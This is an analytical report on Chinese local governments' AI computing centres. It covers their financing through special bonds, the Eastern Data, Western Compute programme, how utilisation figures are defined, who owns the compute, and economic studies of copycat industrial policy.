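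Guicheng, a subdistrict of the city of Foshan, is at the lowest level of urban government. In early 2025 it signed a deal for what it called China's first computing centre built independently by a subdistrict. In Nanhai Media's *Guicheng: Building a "Tropical Rainforest" AI Ecosystem* (2025), Guicheng's deputy director, Bai Yaohui, said officials were already using the project to approach leading model developers and hardware makers. They planned 1,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity, with 100 expected by May 2025. In August 2026, Nanhai, the district that includes Guicheng, was aiming to pass 1,000 PFLOPS by 2028, according to Yangcheng Pai's *Nanhai Plans an AI Cluster* (2026).

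State-owned telecom companies are paying for several of these projects. China Telecom accounts for 30 billion of Rudong's 35 billion yuan, and China Mobile is the investor in Taizhou. Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* describes a computing hub on former farmland in Wuhu, Anhui, run by Huawei and the three national telecom operators. The central government controls all three operators, so if it wanted the chips in these centres for a national project, it could order the operators to provide them without first persuading a county to give up its property.

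### Special bonds and the search for a new property boom

When a local government pays for a data centre itself, it often borrows. One way to do so is through a special-purpose bond, which a provincial government issues for projects such as toll roads or industrial parks. The government is supposed to repay the bond from the project's income, so it does not count towards the ordinary budget deficit.

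In December 2024, the State Council made it easier to use these bonds for computing. Builders of large projects normally have to provide part of the cost as their own capital before they borrow the rest. The State Council added computing equipment to the list of projects whose capital can come from special bonds, and raised the limit on the share of project bonds that provinces can use this way from 25 to 30 per cent.

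Suppose a computing centre costs 1 billion yuan and its owner must provide 200 million. If a special bond supplies that 200 million and banks lend the other 800 million, the centre is financed entirely with borrowed money. If the bond runs for ten years and the chips are out of date after five, the owner will have to buy new chips while still repaying the debt on the old ones.

The central government has also let provinces approve more bond projects themselves. This has sped up borrowing without settling how local governments will repay it, according to *Repayment Question Looms as China Speeds Up Special Bond Issuance* (Cheng Siwei, 2026). When national auditors examined special bonds in nine provinces in 2024, they found problems with the use of 132.6 billion yuan. That figure covers all types of projects, and AI's share is unknown.

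Many local officials hope AI will replace the income and growth that property once brought. In September 2026, the magazine Caixin published a commentary against this idea, *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026). The economist Sheng Songcheng, with Wang and Long, had made the argument at length a few days earlier in *Local Governments Should Avoid "Heavy Investment, Light Consumption" in AI* (2026).

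Property employed tens of millions of people, they write, whereas a centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen staff. Families who buy flats also buy furniture, appliances and cars, but data centres don't create such spending. Property brought local governments money from land sales and taxes, which they could use to prepare more land. Many computing centres make little profit, so each new one needs new public money. Banks could lend against land and buildings, but AI chips are poor collateral because they lose most of their value within a few years.

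Sheng and colleagues estimate that governments and their financing companies make up about 35 per cent of investors in computing centres. They propose that Beijing stop approving new centres in places that use less than 40 per cent of their capacity, and cut those places' bond quotas for the following year. They would also credit officials for cancelling weak projects, because officials now treat each new project as an achievement. This fits Zhou's theory that local leaders invest in what their superiors can see.

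Guizhou's economy has grown fast while its wages have grown slowly, which supports the argument. In *As China's economy lumbers amid property crisis*, Ji quotes another economist, Lu Ting, who also thinks AI is doing less for China's economy than for America's. But the case against data centres applies less well to factories. A memory-chip plant in Hefei or a server factory in Dongguan employs many more people and buys from local suppliers. Server production in Dongkeng added 0.45 percentage points to Dongguan's industrial growth in 2025.

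### Specialised industries, similar data centres

Chinese officials often answer the charge of duplication by pointing to regional specialisation, and they have good examples of provinces that each provide something the others need. Anhui makes chips. Hubei's strong optical industry, centred on Wuhan, supplies the parts that carry data between chips. Guizhou hosts data centres for companies on the coast.

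American Affairs argues that such roles grew out of local conditions, not orders from Beijing. That explanation fits Guizhou, which has rivers and cool air, better than Hefei, where the city used public money to create chip companies. Other places cannot easily copy these industries because they would need Guizhou's climate, Wuhan's decades of work in optics, or a government like Hefei's that can invest billions and is willing to wait for returns.

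Computing centres are much easier to copy, and the specialised provinces are building them too. Anhui has the hub in Wuhu. Hubei has a small 150-PFLOPS centre in the mountains at Lichuan, which Xinhua praises for using more than 80 per cent of its capacity. Xinhua's review of local government meetings in January 2026 reports that Hebei, the province around Beijing, plans national computing bases in two of its cities. Henan, long a railway centre, now wants to be a "computing power hub". The city of Beijing, which already has the country's strongest universities and model developers, intends to raise its computing capacity from 82,000 to more than 130,000 PFLOPS in six months, according to Iris Deng (2026) in *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI "token factories"*.

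Several data centres can make sense when customers need fast responses or have data that they can't send far away. Lichuan's centre, for instance, serves a satellite station next door. The amount of wasted investment therefore depends on who uses the centres and can't be judged from their number.

Duplication can also occur inside a plan for specialisation. Dongguan's plan gives each district and town a role, with liquid cooling in one and high-speed connectors in another, but it assigns the assembly of complete servers to Nizhou island, Dongkeng and a high-tech zone called Songshan Lake. All three may be busy if demand grows fivefold, as the city hopes, but otherwise the new development on Nizhou will compete for orders with a cluster that the city has just spent three years building.

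### How far local support explains the successes

DeepSeek is the most famous company to come out of these places, but Hangzhou's subsidies explain little of its early success. Its owner, High-Flyer, is a Hangzhou hedge fund that bought thousands of AI chips with its own money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at the city's Zhejiang University, and the local technology industry made it easier to find staff. Copying Hangzhou's voucher rules does not give another city these advantages, which took decades to build.

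Lin, a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, argues in *China's AI development* that local governments compete by helping start-ups with funding, paperwork and university partners, without trying to pick winners, so that many teams can try different methods. This is plausible and would help explain why China has so many AI start-ups, but Lin names no company that succeeded because of such help.

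The leading developers now need land and power that their home cities cannot easily provide. DeepSeek and Z.ai, a Beijing company, are building very large data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where both are cheap, according to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). Large projects there need national approval before construction starts. A developer can therefore keep its researchers in Hangzhou and its chips 1,000 kilometres away, where the central government has more say over what gets built.

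Local money mattered much more in Hefei. Chip plants cost billions of yuan before they sell anything, and private investors were reluctant to wait. Without city-owned investors, Nexchip and ChangXin would probably have started later or somewhere else, if at all. This kind of local investment would help a national AGI project, which would need Chinese memory chips whichever city had paid for the factory.

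Hefei is famous because its investments succeeded. If 30 cities each made one risky investment with a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one winner, and visitors would study that city's methods even if it had only been lucky. Hefei has won more than once, which makes pure luck less likely, but it also lost money on plasma screens and solar panels. Hangzhou likewise attracted far more attention after DeepSeek succeeded. A fairer test would follow every city that set up an AI fund in, say, 2018, including those that now get no attention.

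## Measurements of where computing capacity sits and how much is used

A data centre that duplicates one in a neighbouring city may still be worth having if customers keep it busy. Xinhua's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, and that the overall rack occupancy (*shangjia lü*) of its computing facilities was 71.4 per cent. Rack occupancy is the share of server racks that hold equipment, so even a reassuring figure does not show how much that equipment is used.

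English versions of the announcement made this meaning less clear. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) describes the 71.4 per cent as a "rack utilization rate". Xinhua's English service called it the overall utilisation rate of computing facilities, which a reader could easily take to mean that China's chips are in use 71 per cent of the time.

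### Racks, chips and EFLOPS

The occupancy of racks, the metal cabinets that hold servers, matters to whoever built the hall because empty racks earn no rent. But it does not measure how many of China's chips are idle, since an empty rack contains no chips. A city could fill every rack with AI servers that nobody rents and report 100 per cent occupancy. A busy centre with equipment in only half its racks would report 50 per cent, although it had wasted only floor space and power connections, which cost far less than chips. The 71.4 per cent figure also covers computing facilities of every kind, including ordinary data centres that store company records and run websites.

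"Utilisation" is even less precise. An operator may use it for the share of chips that customers have rented, or for the share of time that the chips are running. Engineers who train models often use a stricter measure, the calculations a chip completes for the model as a share of its theoretical maximum. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this number is low even in well-run centres. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry (MIIT), considers 40 to 50 per cent fairly good in its *Research Report on Empowerment by AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025).

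A computing centre's utilisation rate depends on the definition used, which newspapers seldom give. For example, a centre might own 1,000 chips and rent out 600 of them, to customers who run them half the time at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. Its utilisation is 60 per cent if measured by chips rented, 30 per cent if measured by the time all its chips spend running, and 12 per cent if measured by computation done as a share of the theoretical maximum.

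Capacity in EFLOPS depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. The common formats are FP64, FP32 and FP16, which use 64, 32 and 16 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but much faster to process, and AI models still work well enough with them. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations a second at FP16 and 19.5 trillion at ordinary FP32, so a million A100s provide 312 EFLOPS at FP16 or 19.5 EFLOPS at FP32.

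The 2,185 EFLOPS figure is in FP16, according to IT Home's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The government's earlier target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 was in FP32 and covered all computing, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), a study for an Estonian security institute. By that older measure, China had 268 EFLOPS in September 2024. Much of the apparent eightfold increase from 268 to 2,185 EFLOPS in under two years comes from the change of unit. CAICT's FP16 figure for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, so AI capacity grew to about 2.8 times that level in the following year.

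*China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS* (Zhou Yuan and Zhao Yining, 2026) gives the total for the end of September, which was 146 per cent higher than a year before. At roughly 1 PFLOPS per chip, the total equals about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Tianwan site alone has the equivalent of two million by February 2027. The official total combines old and new chips in hundreds of places and counts them at speeds that few reach in practice.

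Totals also depend on what officials count. For 2023, CAICT's blue book on computing power (2025) gives 230 EFLOPS when it counts computing facilities and 435 EFLOPS when it counts the servers that manufacturers shipped over six years. A server that a company keeps in its own office might appear only in the larger total.

The public gets figures on rack occupancy, but better figures on use probably exist. According to IT Home, Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a live database covers 70 per cent of the country's compute and lets the National Data Administration see the running state of each centre.

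### Eastern Data, Western Compute

The central government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute on 17 February 2022. It named eight regions as computing hubs and ten clusters within them where large data centres should be concentrated. Hanso treats the programme as a continuation of national projects from the early 2000s that carry southern water north and western gas and electricity east.

The case for moving computing west started with energy. In 2022, about 80 per cent of China's compute was in the east and 70 per cent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, Irene and Nick's July 2026 analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Western land was also cheap, and the cool air would reduce the cost of cooling servers. Eastern centres would keep work that needs an immediate response, while storage, backup and other work that can tolerate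 delay would move inland. The NDRC also expected capital, skilled people and industry to follow the data west and narrow the gap between rich and poor regions.

The table gives the hubs and clusters with the capacities and targets that Hanso collected, in EFLOPS.

| Hub | Clusters | Reported by 2024 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 | Zhangjiakou: 50 by 2025 |
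| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | No total | Wuhu: over 45 by 2027 |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 | 38 by 2025, not counting Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 | Sichuan: 40 by 2027; Chongqing: 35 by 2026 |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 | 150 by 2025 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 | 100 by 2025 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 | 800 by 2027 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 | 79 by 2025 |

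Even without the Yangtze River Delta, these figures total 278 EFLOPS, more than the 268 for the whole country in September 2024. The National Data Administration, which CAICT cites, put the total for all eight hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025. The discrepancy is at least partly due to differences in precision, since Ningxia reports in FP16 and Zhangjiakou in FP32. Hanso thinks Zhongwei's target of 800 EFLOPS looks unfeasible, though it does appear in Ningxia government documents.

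### Where the capacity went

Irene and Nick argue that what the programme's name describes has mostly not happened. They list the leading provinces and municipalities in CAICT's 2025 data as Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Officially, seven of the ten are in eastern China, Shanxi is in the central region, and only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the west.

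By one account, most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Beijing's has gone to Hebei, Shanghai's to the surrounding provinces, and Shenzhen's to poorer parts of Guangdong. The programme allowed for this, since only four of its eight hubs are remote. Three of the others surround eastern megacities, and the fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two biggest cities in western China.

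The west looks stronger in MIIT's regional figures than in the ranking. In June 2026, according to IT Home, the east had 55.9 per cent of AI computing capacity, the west 32.6, the centre 10.6 and the north-east 0.9. The west therefore had about 710 EFLOPS, close to what the entire country had a year earlier. Its share also appears to have grown since 2022, when four-fifths of all compute was in the east, though the 2022 figure may include ordinary computing. "Fake" is too strong a word for the programme, given that about a third of the country's AI capacity is now in the west. But "west" in these statistics includes Chengdu and Chongqing, and the figures do not show how much of the capacity would have been built there without the programme.

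Provincial rankings need similar care. Jiangsu is third in the ChinaTalk list, but the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports only 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025. That would be 4 per cent of the national total of 1,590 EFLOPS given for that time in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Shanghai, ranked sixth, had already reported 100 EFLOPS in July 2025. Either Jiangsu measures its capacity at a higher numerical precision, or the ranking depends on something besides AI chips.

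### Electricity: 70 per cent of costs or 5 per cent

The NDRC justified the programme partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 per cent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. Both figures can be right, because operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which make up most of the total. If a facility costs 100 yuan in all, with 5 spent on electricity and about 2 on other running costs, electricity is about 70 per cent of operating costs.

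Western solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 in some eastern regions, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. A 400-megawatt facility at full power uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours in three years, which would cost roughly 4.5 billion yuan at the eastern price. If electricity is 5 per cent of the facility's total cost, that total is about 90 billion yuan, and moving west would save at most roughly 2.5 billion, or just under 3 per cent.

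A western site could lose that much through slightly lower use. Three per cent of the facility's capacity is worth about 2.7 billion yuan over the same period, so about ten extra idle days a year would cancel the savings from cheaper power. The cooler climate adds little to those savings. The programme's rules call for eastern centres to use less than 1.25 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, and western centres less than 1.2, a difference of about 4 per cent of the electricity bill.

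Irene and Nick add that data centres need electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers, and cite a 2021 survey in which North, East and South China had 87.5 per cent of the country's data-centre workers. The survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because "North China" normally includes Inner Mongolia.

Some of ChinaTalk's readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that in Chinese economic policy "the west" often means less-developed regions in general, and that the aim was to relieve crowded coastal cities where people and data centres compete for power and water. Moving less urgent computing work to places with spare energy would achieve this even if many of those places were only an hour or two from the coast. Another reader suggested that the programme's real purpose was to move energy east. A third called it a success for local officials, because their superiors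 judge them by statistics that count construction but not idle equipment. None of these readers offered new data, but the third's argument is very close to Zhou's account of visible projects.

The reply about crowding is the most persuasive. Zakaria's estimate concerns the price of power, but a developer that needs 400 megawatts may not find that much near Shanghai at any price. DeepSeek and Z.ai chose Inner Mongolia for its land and power. The NDRC also designed the programme before the AI boom, when servers were cheaper and electricity made up more of the total cost.

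Distance matters less for AI than critics of the programme sometimes suggest. The network delay between the eight hubs is now under 20 milliseconds. CAICT puts the usual limit at 50 milliseconds for a text chatbot, 100 for a talking robot and 200 for image generation, so a western centre could meet the limit in all three cases, with the least margin for chatbots. This weakens The Strategist's argument that AI models serving eastern users have to run in the east because western centres respond too slowly.

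The cost of moving the data may be a bigger obstacle. Hanso reports that a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and that line rental can be 75 per cent of the cost of some computing tasks. Data from Qingyang travel west to Lanzhou before turning back east. Prices are falling on at least some routes. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, said that a much faster line between Jinan and Beijing cost more than a million yuan a year in 2024 and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. But both cities are in the east, so western customers may not get such prices.

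### How full are the data centres?

Published figures for use range from 20 per cent to more than 80. The table sets them side by side.

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | End of June 2026 | Racks filled | All computing facilities in China | MIIT |
| Under 60% | June 2026 | Average utilisation, not defined | AI computing centres nationwide | Head of Infinigence AI |
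| 34–41% | May 2025 | Racks filled | Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | Beijing telecoms association |
| Under 50% | About 2025 | Racks filled | One centre near a western city | *Science and Technology Daily* |
| Under 30% | About 2025 | Installed servers in use | The same centre | *Science and Technology Daily* |
| 20–30% | Not given | Utilisation, not defined | Some western data centres | The Strategist |
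| Over 80% | August 2026 | Utilisation, not defined | Lichuan, Hubei, 150 PFLOPS | Xinhua |
| Over 80% | November 2025 | Compute in use | Ningbo, Zhejiang | CAICT |

The centre described by *Science and Technology Daily*, as Irene and Nick retell it, is more than 20 kilometres outside an unnamed western city. Its builders wanted cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. It costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Just under half the racks are filled, and just under 30 per cent of the servers in them are working, so about 15 per cent of the planned capacity is in use.

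The Strategist contrasts its figure of 20 to 30 per cent with a policy goal of more than 60 per cent. That goal came from a 2021 government plan and applied to racks, so the comparison may be between the share of chips in use and the share of racks filled.

MIIT's 71.4 per cent, the Beijing association's figure for three western clusters and the newspaper's "under 50 per cent" for a single centre all measure rack occupancy. The association also found that many western centres mostly store data, and analysts now call the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage". At Zhongwei, the main business was still renting out rack space. Local authorities there now reward only builders that have found customers and installed equipment.

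The national average can be 71.4 per cent even when some clusters are two-thirds empty, because large centres count for more in the average. The numbers in the next table are invented, except for the result.

| Type of centre | Number | Racks in each | Share filled | Racks filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | 100 | 8,000 | 80% | 640,000 |
| Small local | 200 | 1,000 | 37% | 74,000 |
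| All | 300 | | 71.4% | 714,000 of 1,000,000 |

In this example, most of the country's centres are nearly two-thirds empty. A reporter who visited ten at random would find six or seven like this and might conclude that the official figure was false.

The official average occupancy of 71.4 per cent limits how common such places can be. If every other centre in China were completely full, at most 41 per cent of racks could be in centres that are only 30 per cent full. If the others were at a more realistic 90 per cent, the limit would be 31 per cent. So if the official figure is accurate, most of China's racks cannot be in nearly empty centres. But about 3.9 million of the 13.73 million standard racks China had at the end of 2025 would still be empty.

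CAICT, which has no obvious reason to make its own ministry look bad, says that use of computing capacity varies widely and that AI centres led by local governments or state-owned platforms need to deliver more value. *From China's Cloud Valley to the World's Compute Valley*, which is otherwise favourable to Hohhot, also says the city must make better use of its capacity, even though it has some of the cheapest power in China. Lichuan and Ningbo show that small or local centres can be busy, but CAICT and Xinhua chose them as examples of success, so they may not be typical.

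### Idle chips during a shortage

Chinese technology companies complain that they cannot get enough chips. *Construction of the Computing Network Begins* (Yang Jie and Wang Jinghan, *China Securities Journal*, 2026) reports that Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 3 per cent more than the year before and less than it had planned. Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, blamed a shortage of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and said that for a long time the company could not buy them. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said no chipmaker had enough production capacity to meet demand.

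In the same report, Xia Lixue, head of Infinigence AI, put average utilisation of AI computing centres below 60 per cent. Fang Lei said most customers other than model developers struggle to use even 20 per cent of the GPU capacity they rent for a single purpose. Both executives sell services that promise to fix the problem, so they have a reason to overstate it, but their companies also see how customers use chips.

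Companies that are short of chips often cannot use the idle ones. If 50 cities each have a centre with 500 chips and half of the chips are idle, the country has 12,500 unused chips, but a developer that needs 10,000 in one place cannot find them. The idle chips may also be too old or have too little memory for a leading model. More than ten kinds of chip are in use in China, with incompatible software and communication systems, so even neighbouring centres may be hard to combine.

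Contracts can also leave chips idle. A company that rents a server for a year pays for it even when it has no work to run, and the operator can truthfully report the machine as rented. Fang said some small businesses with irregular traffic would once have had to sign contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, but now pay about 2 million yuan a year because DataCanvas charges them by use.

Some racks may be empty because high-end chips are scarce. US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, and a city can put up a building much faster than it can obtain the hardware to fill it. A March 2026 *Communications Weekly* report, which Irene and Nick cite, lists the lack of high-end chips among the programme's main bottlenecks and notes that some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing. Low rack occupancy therefore does not necessarily indicate weak demand.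 Empty racks alongside a chip shortage fit Yang Peihong's model, in which duplication and underinvestment occur together.

### Clusters of 10,000 chips

A centre's size largely determines what it can do. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. CAICT says that pretraining a foundation model with hundreds of billions of parameters (its learned numbers) requires a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, with a capacity measured in whole EFLOPS. By the figures it cites, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips in 100 days, and Meta used about 16,000 H100s for 54 days for Llama 3. Those models are now old, and the compute needed for leading models has been growing about fourfold a year.

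Many cities have built centres of around 100 PFLOPS, which is enough to fine-tune a smaller model for a particular industry or to run a finished one. CAICT says 90 per cent of training jobs are of this smaller kind, but that pretraining uses 90 to 99 per cent of the compute that goes into training a large model. A local centre can therefore be useful to many customers and still have almost nothing to do with developing frontier AI. Hangzhou's AI computing centre, for example, has served more than 500 local firms and institutions and helped to produce over 30 industry models.

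China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each by the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News. The sources do not include a figure for their share of national computing capacity. China Mobile's centre in Harbin, which CAICT described in 2025 as the largest cluster owned by any telecom operator, has 6.93 EFLOPS. If all 52 were that size, they would have about 360 EFLOPS, or 16 per cent of the national total. The true share must be higher if the technology companies' newer clusters are much bigger, which seems likely because Alibaba says its system can extend to 100,000 chips.

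Distance is becoming less of a barrier to training a model across several centres. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and achieved over 95 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile reported more than 98 per cent for a model with 70 billion parameters. The network operators ran these trials themselves, on well-matched equipment and very fast lines. The results suggest that Beijing could link a few large centres without moving the chips, but they are poor evidence that it could link hundreds of small ones. At the end of 2025 the national computing network could schedule 110 EFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the country's AI capacity.

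### Who owns the compute

China does not publish a breakdown of AI compute by owner, so any estimate of local governments' share is rough. Three kinds of evidence can inform such an estimate.

- **By investor:** the 35 per cent that Sheng and colleagues attribute to local governments and their financing companies counts investors and not chips, so it probably overstates the local share if city centres are smaller than those of the technology giants.
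- **By user:** internet companies account for 53 per cent of the use of AI compute, other services for 18 per cent, government for 9 per cent and telecom companies for 4 per cent, in figures that CAICT cites. Internet companies rent some of this from state-owned operators, and cities rent some of theirs to private firms.
- **By number and size:** *Science and Technology Daily* counted nearly 150 AI computing centre projects in operation at the end of 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. If all 550 now existed at 100 PFLOPS each, they would have 55 EFLOPS, only 2.5 per cent of the total in June 2026. At an average of 400 to 800 PFLOPS, they would have 10 to 20 per cent.

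The count of projects includes some private ones and leaves out all projects started since, so it could be too high or too low. A local government share of 10 to 20 per cent would fit all three kinds of evidence, but this is a guess, and the share could be anywhere from a few per cent to a third.

State-owned firms as a whole must have a considerably larger share, because the three national telecom operators are among the biggest builders. Chinese analysts cited by Hanso think state-owned businesses are probably the leading stakeholders in Eastern Data, Western Compute. China Mobile's Harbin centre alone would make up about a third of the AI capacity in the north-east, which has less than 1 per cent of the national total. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and several state-owned banks have also invested in the hubs. The sources don't give enough data to divide the remainder between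 central state firms and private companies.

Ownership is clearer for the large clusters, which matter most for training frontier models. CAICT's examples of Chinese clusters with 10,000 or more chips all belong to China Telecom, China Mobile, Alibaba or Baidu. If these examples are typical, a national AGI project that used existing chips would have to get most of them from firms the central government controls and a few private companies, and relatively few from local governments.

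## Economic studies of what local industrial policy achieves

Figures on how full China's data centres are do not show whether the subsidies behind them did any good. Economists try to find out by comparing cities or firms that received support with others that didn't. This is difficult because governments choose whom to support. If a city backs an industry that was already growing, the industry's later growth will look like a result of the policy.

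Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, describe national schemes that are obscured by abstract slogans and constantly refer to one another, so even working out what the policies are takes effort. They think economists could learn much more from China's successes and failures than they have so far.

### What happens when cities choose the same industries

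In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used large language models to analyse 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The models classed about 770,000 of them as industrial policies, meaning measures that steer resources towards particular industries to change the economy's long-term structure. The researchers combined outputs from several models for the main tasks and checked a random sample by hand. They matched the policies to company registrations, tax records and sales invoices.

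In an average year, a city targeted about 7 per cent of all industries. Fang and colleagues measured copying by comparing the lists of industries targeted by cities in the same province. If two cities each target 50 industries and 25 appear on both lists, their similarity score is 0.5, while identical lists score 1. The average score rose markedly over the two decades.

Cities whose lists resembled their neighbours' also did more of their trade within their own borders, according to invoices from 2014 to 2018. This is weak evidence that officials kept out rivals' goods, because cities that make the same things have less to sell one another anyway.

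Cities' industrial policies were similar partly because cities tended to target the same industries as their province in the same year. This tendency was stronger in provinces with many cities, where officials face more competitors for promotion. Mayors and party secretaries who transferred to a new city also tended to support the industries that their old city had supported.

Until 2013, the central government's choice of industries had little detectable influence on which ones cities targeted. The link then became clearly positive, and Fang and colleagues call 2013 a turning point towards recentralisation. Local governments were therefore already following Beijing's industrial priorities more closely when the AI boom began.

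Rich cities mostly tried new policy tools first, poorer cities followed, and the central government was usually the last to adopt them. Compute vouchers similarly began as a city pilot and later appeared in national guidance.

The study's most relevant finding for AI is that support for an industry was associated with weaker results in cities that adopted it late. Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities by when each first supported an industry. In early cities, support was associated with more new firms, more new capital, and higher revenue and profits. Late cities attracted less capital, and their new firms were smaller. Firms there gained less revenue and profit from the policy, and some lost. The estimated fall in the number of new firms in late cities was too uncertain to count as a finding.

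Late cities were also less likely to pick industries in which they were already strong. They relied on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, and less often supported research or supply chains. Their mix of tools stayed closer to that of higher-level governments. The manufacturing city in Outlook's investigation, which could not give away some of its vouchers, fits this description well.

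*Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), calls imitation "common and costly". That goes further than the researchers do, since they describe their facts as "only descriptive". The claim's weakest point is timing, because industries often grow fastest when they are young. A city that enters an industry ten years after the pioneer would probably see less growth even if its policy were just as good.

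When a city backed an industry, firms in it received about 6 per cent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt, a sign that banks were willing to lend. The increases were smaller for firms that already existed, at 1.8 per cent and 1.1 percentage points. More companies entered the industry, especially where cities offered subsidies or land. Productivity also rose, but the effect was short-lived.

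### Central direction can also go wrong

Even if copying wastes money, stronger central control may not be a good remedy. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 distinct policies through 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports from two decades. They found that top-down industrial policies tended to suit local conditions badly and did less for industrial growth.

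Luo and colleagues also found that competition among officials distorts how policies spread, which makes the policies less effective. They estimated the cost of both problems and concluded that China's economy had lost far more than it gained from centralising policymaking. The weakest part of any such calculation is its estimate of how industries would have grown under policies that governments did not adopt.

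The two document studies suggest that more control could stop cities outbidding one another but still leave many of them with the same kind of unsuitable data centre. The studies are a poorer guide to a frontier AI project because they average over thousands of ordinary policies, whereas the whole aim of such a project is to put as many chips as possible in one place.

### Testing the effect of AI policies

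In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) counted 1,343 regional AI policies from 2016 to 2022 and studied more than 3,000 listed firms over the same years.

A difference-in-differences study would compare the change in productivity at firms in provinces that issued AI policies with the change at firms elsewhere. The comparison correctly estimates the policies' effect only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

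Zeng and colleagues instead used instrumental variables to test whether AI makes firms more productive. Well-run firms may invest more in AI, so the study used only the part of a firm's AI investment that could be predicted from the number of policies in its province. This works if the policies affect productivity solely by changing what firms do with AI.

That is a strong assumption, because a province that issues many AI policies may also build better networks, cut taxes and buy more from local companies, all of which could raise sales directly. Zeng and colleagues report that the policies did not predict productivity among firms that had no AI assets or were hiring no AI staff. This check is useful, but it can't rule out other help that went only to AI firms.

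Policies were associated with slightly more AI activity. A one-unit increase in the policy measure raised a firm's AI score by about 0.02, or 3 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms' scores are spread). The score includes mentions of AI in annual reports as well as hiring and equipment, so part of the increase may come from firms writing more about AI rather than using it more.

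Zeng and colleagues gave each field a readiness score from 0 to 1, based on how often its technology appears in AI patents. Investment in AI had better results for firms in fields with high readiness, but even there a gain is hard to find. In the basic estimate, a one-point rise in a firm's AI score lowers its revenue per employee the following year by about 3 per cent if its field's readiness is 0, and by almost exactly zero if readiness is 1.

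The estimated advantage of high readiness becomes 10 to 20 times larger when the policies are used as an instrument. The more likely explanation is that the policies predict AI investment too weakly, although Zeng and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the true effect is bigger than the ordinary estimates suggest. The usual test of an instrument's strength gives about 8, below the common rule of thumb of 10, and weak instruments can produce very large errors. Taken literally, the estimates would also mean that AI investment lowers productivity in every field, including the most AI-ready ones.

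### Two studies of compute

Dong Zhu, Dong Siying and Ma Pengfei (2026), in *How does the “East-to-West Computing Resource Transfer” Project Empower Data Elements?*, treat Eastern Data, Western Compute as a natural experiment. They use difference-in-differences to compare listed firms inside and outside the hub regions, with 24,146 firm-year observations from 2014 to 2023. They date the programme's start to 2021, when the NDRC and other agencies published the plan for the hubs. The outcome is a score, generated by language models from each firm's annual report, for how far the firm develops and uses its data.

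After 2021, the score rose by 0.0101 more in the hub regions than elsewhere, which is 12.9 per cent of the average score. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 3 to 23 per cent. Before 2021 the two groups had followed similar trends. The effect was still positive when a count of digital patents replaced the text score, a check in case firms were only writing about data.

The comparison is flawed because the hub regions include Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, home to much of China's technology industry. Anything else that made firms there more interested in data after 2021, such as the release of ChatGPT, would look like an effect of the hubs. A firm's address is also weak evidence of whose machines it uses, because the programme was supposed to let a company in Shanghai rent capacity in Guizhou.

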